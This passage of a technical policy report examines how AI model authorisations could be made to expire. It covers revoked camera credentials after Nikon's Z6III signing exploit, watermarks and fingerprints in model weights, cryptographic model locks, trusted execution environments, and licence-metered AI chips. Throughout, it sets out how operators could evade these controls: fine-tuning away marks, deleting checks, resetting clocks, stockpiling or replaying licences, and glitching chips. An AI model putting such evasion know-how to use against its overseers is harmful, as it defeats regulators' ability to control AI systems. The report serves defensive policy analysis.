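The Notary Project, which makes tools for signing software, uses a different rule. Its timestamps protect a signature after the certificate expires but not after it is revoked, because the problem that led to the revocation may have begun earlier. If a thief copies a key on 1 March and the owner notices and revokes the certificate on 10 March, forgeries made in those nine days have timestamps from before the revocation. C2PA's rule would accept them. The Notary Project's rule would reject them, along with everything the owner signed honestly. That makes it safer for a stolen key, but C2PA's rule fits better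 when a regulator withdraws a permission on a known date, since the earlier files really did come from an authorised system.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon had to make such a revocation in 2025. On 27 August it released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera, which it described as its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. Owners could load a certificate from Nikon's cloud service onto the camera, which would then sign each picture.

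The photographer Adam Horshack soon found how to make the camera sign pictures it hadn't taken. In multiple-exposure mode, the camera combines several shots, and the user can choose an existing raw file as the first one. The camera did not check whether that file was authentic, according to Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary*. Horshack first used the flaw to get a valid credential for a picture taken with a camera that had no certificate.

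Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack later generated an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a raw file from a second Z6III that had no certificate. He used that file as the first exposure, and his certified camera signed an exact copy of the AI image.

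The suspension stopped new owners from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud, and an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw had no reason to connect. Around 19 September, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures could no longer be used as proof of origin.

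Honest photographers lost their credentials along with everyone else. Timestamps could not have helped Nikon tell genuine pictures from false ones, because the flaw had existed from the start and both kinds dated from the same weeks.

Even after the revocation, Horshack's false pictures still passed by default. C2PA's software kit contained code to look up a revocation, but the available checking tools did not run it unless told to. When Horshack forced the look-up, his pictures failed. Nikon could not change other people's tools, so Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make the look-up its default.

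Nikon promised to announce on its cloud website when the service would return, but no announcement was apparent by early October 2026. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost as NX Tether gains new camera* lists changes to exposure, autofocus and remote shooting in firmware 2.01, but doesn't mention credentials. It is therefore unclear whether Nikon has fixed the flaw.

An expiry date would have limited some of the damage. A camera whose certificate expired after a month would have stopped producing acceptable signatures even if its owner never connected it to the cloud, and checkers would not have needed to look up revocations. But expiry would not have invalidated the pug picture if it had a trusted timestamp, because Horshack's camera signed it while the certificate was still valid.

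### When a file loses its credential

Content Credentials are much easier to remove than watermarks. People often remove them by accident, by taking a screenshot or exporting a picture through a program that discards metadata. Fastly's *C2PA support enhancements available for all Image Optimizer customers* warns that resizing or reformatting an image can strip the credential, and Fastly now offers customers a setting that preserves it. Sony created its new verification service partly in response to social media platforms that strip credentials from uploaded pictures.

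As with watermarks, a verifier can conclude little from a missing credential, and the company in July could simply stop attaching them.

A provider can make a credential recoverable by pairing it with a watermark. The provider stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides a reference to that copy in the picture as a watermark. If someone posts a screenshot, a verifier reads the watermark and uses the reference to retrieve the manifest. C2PA calls this a durable Content Credential. A verifier can also search the repository by fingerprint, a number computed from the picture that stays about the same after small changes. This needs no watermark, but it can match the wrong picture.

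This arrangement works well with expiry dates because the watermark only has to carry a short reference, while the manifest holds the certificate, its dates and the timestamp. It resembles the permission number and public register described earlier, except that each file has its own entry.

But the recovered manifest contains the hash of the original picture, and a screenshot has a different hash, so no cryptographic check connects the signature to the screenshot. The verifier can confirm that the company signed some picture on 15 May and can compare the two pictures by eye. Somebody could also copy the watermark from a genuine picture onto a fake one, which would lead the verifier to a genuine manifest for the wrong picture.

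### Signed model files

Developers can also sign a model's weights. Nobody can spot tampering by reading the billions of numbers that make up the weights, so Google (2025) recommends signatures so that users can confirm they have the model its developer released. In April 2025, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for signing models. It handles models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025).

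Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the tool hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes. The developer then signs the list. NVIDIA, which signs its own models in this format, explains that a single signature covers the weights, settings and tokenizer. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

Developers can sign models with their own long-term keys or with Sigstore, a public service for signing open-source software. With Sigstore, a developer logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new key to that account. The developer's tool signs the model, Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and the tool discards the private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a verifier giving the account name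 and login provider it expects. The verifier also uses the recorded time to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

Almost everyone who checks the model does so after the certificate has expired, and the signature still passes. The certificate's short life protects the developer, because a thief who steals the key an hour later cannot use it. The public log also lets developers notice if somebody else signs a model in their name.

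If the company signed its weights on 1 January 2027, the signature would still verify on 10 July. It would show who signed those exact weights and when, but not whether the company may still run them. NVIDIA notes that the format has room for optional metadata, so a regulator could sign the weights itself and include an expiry date of 30 June 2027. However, the weights work just as well without the signature file, and the company controls the software that would have to check the date.

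The company could also change one weight slightly. The model would give practically the same answers, but its hash would no longer match the regulator's list. An inspector who obtained the altered file could show that it was not the signed version, but could not use the signature to show where it came from.

An Internet-Draft by Sharif would extend signing from a model's stored weights to the running system. It would tie a signing key to a particular running copy of the model and sign each answer that copy gives. Internet-Drafts are proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and they are not standards.

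## Can a model's weights carry a lasting mark?

A signature on a model file fails as soon as someone changes a single weight. The green list, Gumbel sampling and SynthID-Text all watermark the output when the software picks a token, after the model has computed its probabilities. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that anyone who has the weights can sample from the original probabilities instead. If the company in the July case has its own copy of the model, it can produce text without a watermark this way.

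A mark in the weights does not depend on the sampling software. Researchers designed such marks for developers who suspect somebody is running a stolen copy of their model. A regulator could use them to find out whether a system running in July is the model it authorised only until June, and whose copy it is.

### Bits written into the parameters

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, describe what they believed to be the first method:

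1. The owner chooses a string of bits and a secret matrix *X* of random numbers, with one row for each bit.
2. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a cost *E*₀, which measures the network's errors. The owner trains on *E*₀ + λ*E*ᴿ instead. The extra cost *E*ᴿ is low when each row of *X*, multiplied by the weights of one layer and added up, gives a positive sum for a 1 and a negative sum for a 0. The number λ sets how much the extra cost counts.
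3. To read the mark, the owner computes the sums again and notes their signs.

A large network can do its task about equally well with many different sets of weights, so training can find a set that also carries a mark. Uchida and colleagues put a 256-bit mark into 576 values in one layer of an image classifier. The marked classifier's error rate was 7.97 per cent, compared with 8.04 per cent without the mark. All the bits were still readable after pruning removed 65 per cent of the parameters.

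In an unrelated network, each bit would match about half the time, so a full match by chance is practically impossible. But the verifier needs the weights, and the company could hand over a different file from the one it is running.

### Secret inputs with prearranged answers

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a mark that a verifier can check by querying the model. The owner collects a secret set of inputs, called triggers, assigns a wrong answer to each, and trains the model on these pairs along with the ordinary data. The marked model behaves normally except on the triggers. To test a suspected copy, the owner submits the triggers and counts how many of the assigned answers it returns.

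Suppose there are 20 triggers, and an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the assigned answer to each. The probability of at least *k* matches is the sum of C(20, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(20−*i*) for *i* from *k* to 20, where C(20, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* triggers out of 20. The table also shows this probability if the chance rate is really 10 per cent, and how often the test detects a copy in which later training has left each trigger only a 50 per cent chance of working.

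| Matches required | False positives, 1% chance rate | False positives, 10% chance rate | Altered copies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 32% | 99.98% |
| 5 | 1 in 730,000 | 4.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 600 trillion | 1 in 140,000 | 59% |
| 20 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in a million |

Requiring all 20 matches would protect other developers extremely well from false accusations but miss almost every altered copy. Five matches is a reasonable threshold for testing a single suspect if the chance rate really is 1 per cent. It is less suitable for a wide search, because an owner who tested 200,000 unrelated models would have about a 24 per cent chance of making at least one false accusation.

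The owner has to measure how often unmarked models match the trigger images by chance. *Creating an Unremovable Watermark to Protect Intellectual Property*, from the University of Maryland computing institute UMIACS, gives odds of 1 in 10 billion for ten matches, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance for each image if the matches are independent. They are not independent if unrelated models make the same mistakes, which can happen.

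*Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) describes a scheme in which this problem is severe. Its triggers are slightly altered images that fool most models, and the owner trains the marked model to classify them correctly. But developers often train models on such images to make them more reliable, so the test can wrongly identify an unmarked model as a copy.

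### A different mark for each copy

If every operator receives the same marked model, the mark shows where the model came from but not who is running it. Uchida and colleagues suggest that an owner fine-tune a different mark into each copy before distributing it. These marks are often called fingerprints, but they are unrelated to the fingerprints that verifiers use to find pictures in a repository. This method requires the developer to deliver each copy separately, because everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file.

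*EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that an inspector can read by asking a question with many correct answers, such as a request for five random integer solutions to *x*(*x* − 90) < 0. Any five different whole numbers from 1 to 89 are correct. There are 89 × 88 × 87 × 86 × 85, or about 4.98 billion, ways to choose and order them, which is enough for one answer to encode any 32-bit payload. The owner numbers these answers in order, so that "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" means 0 and "1, 2, 3, 4, 6" means 1. A program then edits one layer of the model until it gives the answer that stands for the chosen payload. A secret seed determines the numbers in the question, so outsiders don't know what to ask.

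Li and colleagues tested this on five open models. Writing 32 bits took less than 20 seconds, compared with almost two hours for an earlier fine-tuning method. They recovered every payload, including 128-bit ones spread over four questions, and the models' benchmark scores barely changed.

Thirty-two bits could hold a 16-bit permission number and a 14-bit expiry date, with two bits left over. Nobody has tested this use. An unmarked model would also answer the question, and about 86 per cent of the possible answers decode to some 32-bit string, many of them with a valid date. A model that answered "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", for example, would appear to carry permission number 0 and the first date in the calendar. The issuer should therefore scramble the payload with a secret key and use further questions to check it.

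### Marks that reach ordinary text

Someone who finds a text online can't query the system that wrote it, so the mark has to be in the text itself. For that, the weights have to make the model favour certain words under ordinary sampling.

One way to put a mark in a model's weights is to train the model on watermarked text. Gu, Li and colleagues found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that a model can learn to produce a watermark this way, although watermarks that distort the text less are harder to learn.

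Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, instead add a fixed, secret random amount to each token's logit, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. This resembles a single green list that favors some tokens more than others. The detector adds up the amounts for the tokens in a text, counting each distinct token once. The total should be near zero for unmarked text and clearly positive for marked text.

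Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, removing the mark takes a change to the model nearly √*n* times as large as adding it, where *n* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √*n* is about 224. A change that large should ruin the model's writing. The proof assumes that the attacker's uncertainty about the original values follows a normal distribution centred on the marked ones. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only the values that carry the mark.

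The guarantee is weak for short texts. It limits the share of marked texts that the detector misses to e^(−ε⁴*T*), where *T* is the number of different tokens. With ε = 0.3 and 100 different tokens, the limit is 44 per cent. Most responses in the tests, which were about 300 tokens long, had fewer than 100 different tokens. The detector still found at least 80 per cent of the marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more.

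Gloaguen and colleagues raise a more practical objection. No prominent open model has a place in its last layer for these added amounts, so the developer has to add a new component, which an operator could easily recognise and leave out.

Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin's *GaussMark* (2025) avoids this by adding random noise to weights that the model already has. For any text, the detector computes how each of these weights would have to change to make the text more likely. It then measures how closely the secret noise follows that direction:

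*z* = **ε** · **g** / (σ‖**g**‖).

Here **ε** is the secret noise, σ is its standard deviation and **g** is the direction the detector computed. For text written without the mark, *z* follows a standard normal distribution, so the thresholds used for the green list apply here too. The mark does not slow generation, but *GaussMark* calls for more research on text quality before anyone deploys the method.

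*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds several green lists into the model's last layer. The meaning of the preceding text determines which list the model uses more often, so a paraphrase tends to lead to the same list. After another language model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still found 91 per cent of those from Llama 2 7B and 79 per cent from Mistral 7B, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The figures for GaussMark were 55 and 41 per cent.

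The OpenStamp detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original. The developer must keep the original weights secret, because anyone who had both sets of weights could subtract one from the other and find the mark. A developer therefore can't use OpenStamp on a model that is already public. The detector's score for unmarked text also varies with the text's source, so no single false positive rate holds for all sources.

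### Changes to the model

People often alter open models for ordinary reasons. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Pruning sets less important weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of several models, and fine-tuning trains a model further on new data. Gloaguen and colleagues made each of these changes to marked versions of Llama 2 7B, then generated 100 texts of 200 tokens from each altered model. The table shows how many texts the detectors identified as marked at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

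| Change to the model | Green list learned in training | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98–100% | not tested | 91–97% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked model | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
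| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

The marks survive quantisation and pruning because both methods aim to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on general text damages the marks much more, without making the model write worse. This doesn't contradict the proof by Christ and colleagues, which assumes that an attacker lacks the information about good text that the fine-tuning data provides.

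The last row shows that a single text is hard to judge, but an inspector who can question the system can test many answers. If 22 of 100 answers test positive when 5 would be expected by chance, the result is almost eight standard deviations above chance. This works only if the false positive rate is 5 per cent for the kind of text the inspector collects.

OpenStamp did better in its developers' own tests, but its mark also weakened when they fine-tuned models. After they trained a marked Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, the detector still found all of the model's continuations of news articles but only 70 per cent of its answers to instructions. The learned green list's figures were 95 and 9 per cent. The figures for instructions matter more for a company that sells a chatbot, because its customers mostly see such answers.

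Training on more watermarked text helps the mark survive fine-tuning, but takes much more computation. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to learn a green list from about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found the watermark in 81 per cent of the texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when the model had learned from the usual number of tokens. Starting from an untrained model and using watermarked text throughout raised the detection rate to 91 per cent.

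EditMark's payloads also survived moderate changes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models for three rounds on 2,000 web texts. They could still read more than 90 per cent of the 32-bit answers from four of the five models, but clearly fewer from Qwen-7B. All the answers survived 8-bit quantisation, but 4-bit quantisation destroyed some. Heavy pruning also destroyed some, but made the models worse at their normal tasks.

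The University of Maryland researchers proved that no small change to the weights can remove their trigger mark. The proof does not cover larger changes, and fine-tuning can make large changes to the weights while leaving the model useful.

Someone can also copy a model by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a text watermark can pass to the new model. *eIQ Watermarking Extension*, the chip maker NXP's guide to its marking tool for image models, makes the same claim for the tool's trigger marks but gives no test results.

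### Two claims to one model

The tiny false positive rates for triggers apply only if the owner chose the triggers and answers without having seen the suspect model. Otherwise, anybody can find 20 pictures that a model gets wrong, record its answers and present the pictures and answers as secret triggers, and all 20 will match. A rival can similarly forge a mark in the parameters of any network by drawing random rows for the matrix *X* and reversing the sign of each row that gives the wrong bit. The network then appears to contain whatever string of bits the rival wants.

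Owners can protect themselves with a cryptographic commitment, which Adi and colleagues build into their scheme. The owner combines each trigger and its answer with a random string, hashes the result and publishes the hash with a trusted timestamp before releasing the model. The hash does not reveal the trigger, and the owner cannot later substitute another one. In a dispute, the owner reveals a trigger, its answer and the random string. The verifier checks them against the hash and submits the trigger to the suspect model. A rival who invented a claim after the release cannot produce a commitment dated before the release.

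Once an owner has revealed a trigger, others can train a model to answer it differently. The owner can therefore commit to each trigger separately and reveal only a few at a time. If each trigger has a 1 per cent chance of matching by luck, the chance that five out of five match is 1 in 10 billion, so 20 triggers would be enough for four disputes. Adi and colleagues also propose a way to prove ownership without revealing the secret, but Namba and Sakuma note that it requires a trusted third party and often takes a lot of resources in practice.

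A rival who has a marked model can add a genuine second mark, and then both parties pass the test. An earlier commitment helps settle the dispute. The real owner should also have a copy without the rival's mark, while the rival's copies all contain the owner's mark unless adding the second one damaged it.

The EditMark tests show that a second mark can remove the first, although NXP says it does not. When a rival knew the method but not the wording of the questions, between 4 and 74 per cent of the original answers survived, depending on the model. When the rival also knew most of the wording, 3 to 40 per cent survived.

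NXP's tool shows how a developer can keep the necessary records. The developer makes a secret drawing, such as one of a cow, and the tool lays it over some of the training images. In NXP's example, a model that classifies playing cards learns to label an ace as a jack whenever the cow appears on it. Other training images show different drawings on aces, or the cow on other cards, all correctly labeled, so that only the cow on an ace triggers the wrong answer.

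NXP warns that a copyist could claim to have used the same mark independently, or to have created it first. Owners therefore need clear records of when they chose the mark and when they inserted it. The tool produces an email report as a time-stamped record. A commitment with a trusted timestamp would be stronger evidence, because a court would not have to rely on the developer's email system.

A commitment cannot protect triggers that have leaked. Anyone who knows them can train them into an unrelated model and accuse its operator of using a copy, so sharing triggers leads to the same disputes as sharing a watermark key.

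### The company's copy in July

Suppose that in January the regulator has the number 417 written into the company's copy of the model. On 10 July, an inspector asks the secret question, decodes 417 and finds in the public register that the company's permission ended on 30 June.

The number may survive some fine-tuning if the regulator repeats it in the answers to four questions. If each answer independently has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, at least two correct copies will remain 99.6 per cent of the time.

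An expiry date in the weights would be much less useful, because the regulator can change an entry in the register but could not change the date in a copy of the model that the company already had. The company, however, could try to replace the date with a later one, since Li and colleagues have published the method and the edit takes seconds.

The regulator could prevent forged dates by signing the payload. A 512-bit signature would need 16 questions, four times as many as Li and colleagues tested, and a single wrong bit would invalidate the signature. Stopping the model from running after its expiry date would still require a locked model or some control over the hardware.

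None of these marks can date a text found online. The number 417 also can't show that the company is still running the version the regulator approved. The mark is meant to survive fine-tuning, so the inspector would read the same number even if the company had since trained the model to do something the regulator never allowed. To detect that, the inspector would need access to the weights the company is using, to compare the file's hash with the signed original.

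## Can a model be made to stop when its authorisation ends?

The company's model keeps answering questions after the inspector reads the number 417 on 10 July, because a mark only shows that a permission has expired. To enforce the expiry, the regulator needs a lock, which withholds something the model cannot run without, such as a decryption key or a working chip. Unlike a mark, a lock works even if nobody inspects the system.

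### The clock problem

A model's weights contain no clock, so any date has to come from outside. When the model runs on the company's machines, the company supplies the date and can set the clock back. A developer could train the model to refuse whenever the prompt gives a date after 30 June, but the company writes the prompt and can put an earlier date in it.

The company can also delete the check. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs a model only after verifying a signed permission. Anyone who has the whole program can find the line that does this check, remove it and run the original model. A stronger signature would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to forge it.

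An expiry can be enforced only if it depends on something the operator cannot set or remove. This could be a clock sealed in tamper-resistant hardware, a meter that measures how much the system has run, or a key that the regulator sends only while the authorisation lasts.

### Locks inside the model

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, make the check harder to remove by scrambling the weights themselves:

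1. The owner picks a master key, and a standard formula derives a separate key for each weight.
2. A program writes each weight in binary and flips every bit for which the weight's key has a 1.
3. It looks up the result in a fixed table that replaces each byte with another, and stores the replacement instead of the original weight.

Suppose one byte of a weight is 10110010 and its key is 11100001. Flipping the weight's bits wherever the key has a 1 gives 01010011. A table from the widely used AES cipher then replaces this with 11101101. To use the model, a customer supplies the master key with every query, and the program reverses these steps.

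Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested this on three small image classifiers, which were as accurate as before with the right key but no better than random guessing with wrong ones. Retraining the locked classifiers on 10 per cent of the training data did not help either. But an attacker with that much data could ignore the locked weights and train a new network, so the test shows only that the locked weights are a useless starting point. Unlocking noticeably slowed the largest classifier, which had 1.25 million weights, and a language model with 7 billion weights has about 5,600 times as many.

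*AUTHNET* (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the weights readable and puts the key in the input. The customer alters each picture with a secret pattern, multiplying the pixels by one set of numbers and adding another. The pattern activates a few normally inactive neurons in the middle of the network. The owner trains the later layers to classify a picture correctly only when those neurons are active, so there is no separate check to delete.

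In tests on six image classifiers, the lock lowered accuracy for customers with the key by about one percentage point on average. Without the key, average accuracy was about 22 per cent. The lock weakened when Cai and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on other collections of pictures. In the worst case, accuracy on the original task without the key rose from 22 to 49 per cent.

Both schemes are meant to stop a thief who never had the key. In the July case, however, the company has had the key since January, and the key still works because it never changes. The company could even use the Deep-Lock key once to unlock all the weights and save them, after which it would no longer need the key. For devices, Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest storing the key in a security chip that the user cannot read. Such a chip could stop unlocking the model after 30 June, but only if it had a reliable source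 for the date.

### A permission for every answer

OML ("open-access, monetisable and loyal") is a proposal for models that people can download but need permission to use. The user sends a hash of each prompt to the owner, who returns a token computed from the hash and a secret key. The model is supposed to give a good answer only if the token matches the prompt.

If the regulator issued the tokens, it could stop issuing them at midnight on 30 June. A token from June would still work in July, but only for its original prompt, so the company could not run new prompts.

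The hard part is tying the token to the model's calculations so closely that nobody can separate them. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model. This technique would scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. No practical version exists for large models.

Even a perfect lock would not prevent copying. Cheng and colleagues prove that an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers can always reconstruct what the model does. An ordinary attacker can make a copy by distillation from a limited number of answers. To prevent this, the owner must keep the number of authorised answers below a limit proportional to

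(*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where *d* measures the complexity of the model, ε is the copy's average squared error and δ is the chance that the copying fails. An attacker who wants half the error needs up to four times as many answers. A company that serves customers for six months could collect millions of authorised answers, and a copy trained on them would need no tokens in July.

Another option is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The company would run an encrypted model and get encrypted answers that only the regulator could decrypt. After 30 June, the regulator would stop decrypting them. This would enforce the deadline without a clock on the company's machine. However, Cheng and colleagues say the method often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. At that rate, an answer that takes ten seconds would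 take about three hours to twelve days.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues implemented, uses fingerprints in the weights to detect unauthorised use afterwards, but does not stop the model. An operator caught breaking the rules loses a deposit. If an operator answers a share α of queries without permission, the chance of detecting this with *n* secret test questions is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is a tenth, 44 questions give a 99 per cent chance of detection. This assumes that every fingerprint works, although fine-tuning removed some of them in the tests.

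### Encrypted weights and short-lived keys

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Cheng and colleagues describe a lock in which the developer encrypts the model's weights so that only a particular program inside this environment can decrypt them. For each query, the program checks the user's permission before it decrypts the weights and runs the model.

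To add an expiry, the regulator could keep the decryption key and send it to the program for one day at a time. The program would erase the key and the decrypted weights at the end of each day. But if the program takes the time from the company's computer, the company can prevent the key from ever expiring by changing that computer's clock.

The program could instead count answers. After 100,000 answers, for example, it would erase the key and ask the regulator for it again. From 1 July, the regulator would refuse. Each request would contain a new random number, and the program would accept only a reply that included that number, so the company couldn't restart the machine and replay a reply from June.

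This works only if the company cannot break into the environment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that the physical security of existing environments does not address an untrusted operator with sole access to the machine. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Nvidia's early-access version for AI chips supported only a single server in April 2025. Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

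A single leak of the unencrypted weights defeats the lock permanently. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. If an employee copies it in February, the company can still run that copy in July, after the regulator has stopped sending keys. For the same reason, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them later. A leaked model still needs chips to run on, so the regulator could try to control those.

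### A chip that needs a licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how an AI chip could stop working unless a regulator keeps supplying it with licences. Petrie calls this offline licensing, because the chip needs no connection to the regulator. The owner can collect the chips' identification numbers, email them to the regulator and load the licences it sends back.

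Each licence is a small file that contains the chip's device ID, a licence ID and an allowance of clock cycles, which are the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file. The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It then looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
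3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records the licence ID in secure memory, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. Many chips have several hardware clocks, so comparing these clocks may reveal tampering. Counting cycles also means the chip doesn't have to keep track of the date, because it only has to count how much of its allowance is left.

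Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz completes 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. At 1 gigahertz it would last 11.6 days, but the chip would do no more work in total.

To run one chip continuously from 1 January to 30 June, the company would need 27 such licences. The regulator would enforce the deadline by sending no more licences, but the chips would not stop exactly at midnight. If the company loaded its last licence just before then, the chip could run at full speed until the evening of 7 July. Smaller licences would shorten this overrun but require more frequent deliveries. In the basic design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power, so switching it off would not save the allowance for later.

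### Getting round the licence

The simplest attack is to use one licence many times. The chip rejects a licence ID it has already used, but this fails if the owner can restore an old copy of the memory that records used IDs. Signing the record does not help, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie therefore suggests recording licences in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore.

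A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each licence burned one fuse and lasted 10¹⁵ cycles, 100 fuses would cover 681 days of continuous use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that an AI chip has a working life of about three years, so the fuses would run out first. Daily licences would use them up in 100 days. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a request with a new random number each time it starts, as in the scheme for encrypted weights. The device ID prevents the owner from using one licence on many chips.

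Stockpiling is a greater danger to an expiry date, because the licences themselves do not expire. Suppose the company collects all 27 licences for a chip but runs it only half the time, loading a licence only when it needs one. On 30 June it has 13 unused licences, enough to run the chip until late September. Petrie proposes that the regulator send more licences only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used the earlier ones. The company could then stockpile no more than the regulator allows it to hold in advance.

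The company could also try to install older firmware that doesn't require a licence. The manufacturer signed this firmware, so the signature check alone would not block it. The chip therefore stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and will not start with anything older. However, somebody has to raise that number on every chip after an update. If one version has a flaw, the company can exploit it indefinitely on chips it never updates, so the regulator needs evidence that every chip has been updated.

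Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can write unlimited licences. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from more than one authority, for example two out of three. A thief who stole the manufacturer's firmware key could remove the licence check, and so could an employee who hid a back door in an official update.

Physical attacks are the main weakness of a design that relies on firmware alone. An attacker might interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signal or disable the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe another method, in which the attacker disturbs the power supply just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip lacks the right protection, the check can pass when it should fail.

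Petrie proposes comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. He also recommends surprise inspections and packaging that reveals tampering. He accepts that a skilled attacker might still defeat the lock on one chip, but argues that doing so reliably on thousands would be difficult and expensive. That argument is stronger for a large training project than for the July case, since a company may need only a few chips to run a small model.

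### Hardware proposals in 2026

Some companies already license hardware functions. Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain processor features. Petrie thought a firmware version for AI chips could be ready within a year. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 suggests that the chip has the necessary security features, but does not specify how much secure memory is free to record licences.

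*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a dedicated security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make this secure enough. Packaging that reveals tampering may be enough if inspectors visit occasionally and the company using the chips wants to avoid being caught, but the hardware has to withstand attack if the company is willing to break the lock openly.

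A more ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Petrie and Aarne describe its two main parts as a guarantee processor that monitors what an AI chip does and a secure enclosure around the hardware. The enclosure could permanently disable the chip if somebody tried to open it. The guarantee processor would have a reliable real-time clock, so it could enforce a calendar date such as 30 June. Authorised parties could also update the rules it enforces.

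Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. An early prototype measures power consumption but is still far from being a chip that enforces a deadline. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built FlexHEG into new chips, these would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Even if that work began in January 2027, it would not be complete before the autumn of 2030. Adding the parts to existing chips would be faster, but they might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

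US legislation has focused on where chips are rather than when they should stop. In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. That week, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where its processors are.

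The Chip Security Act would not require operating licences. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring a "kill switch". But *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, points out that the proposal also directed officials to study further mechanisms, including one that could shut a chip down. Such a study could lead to a licence requirement later.

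### Objections to licensed chips

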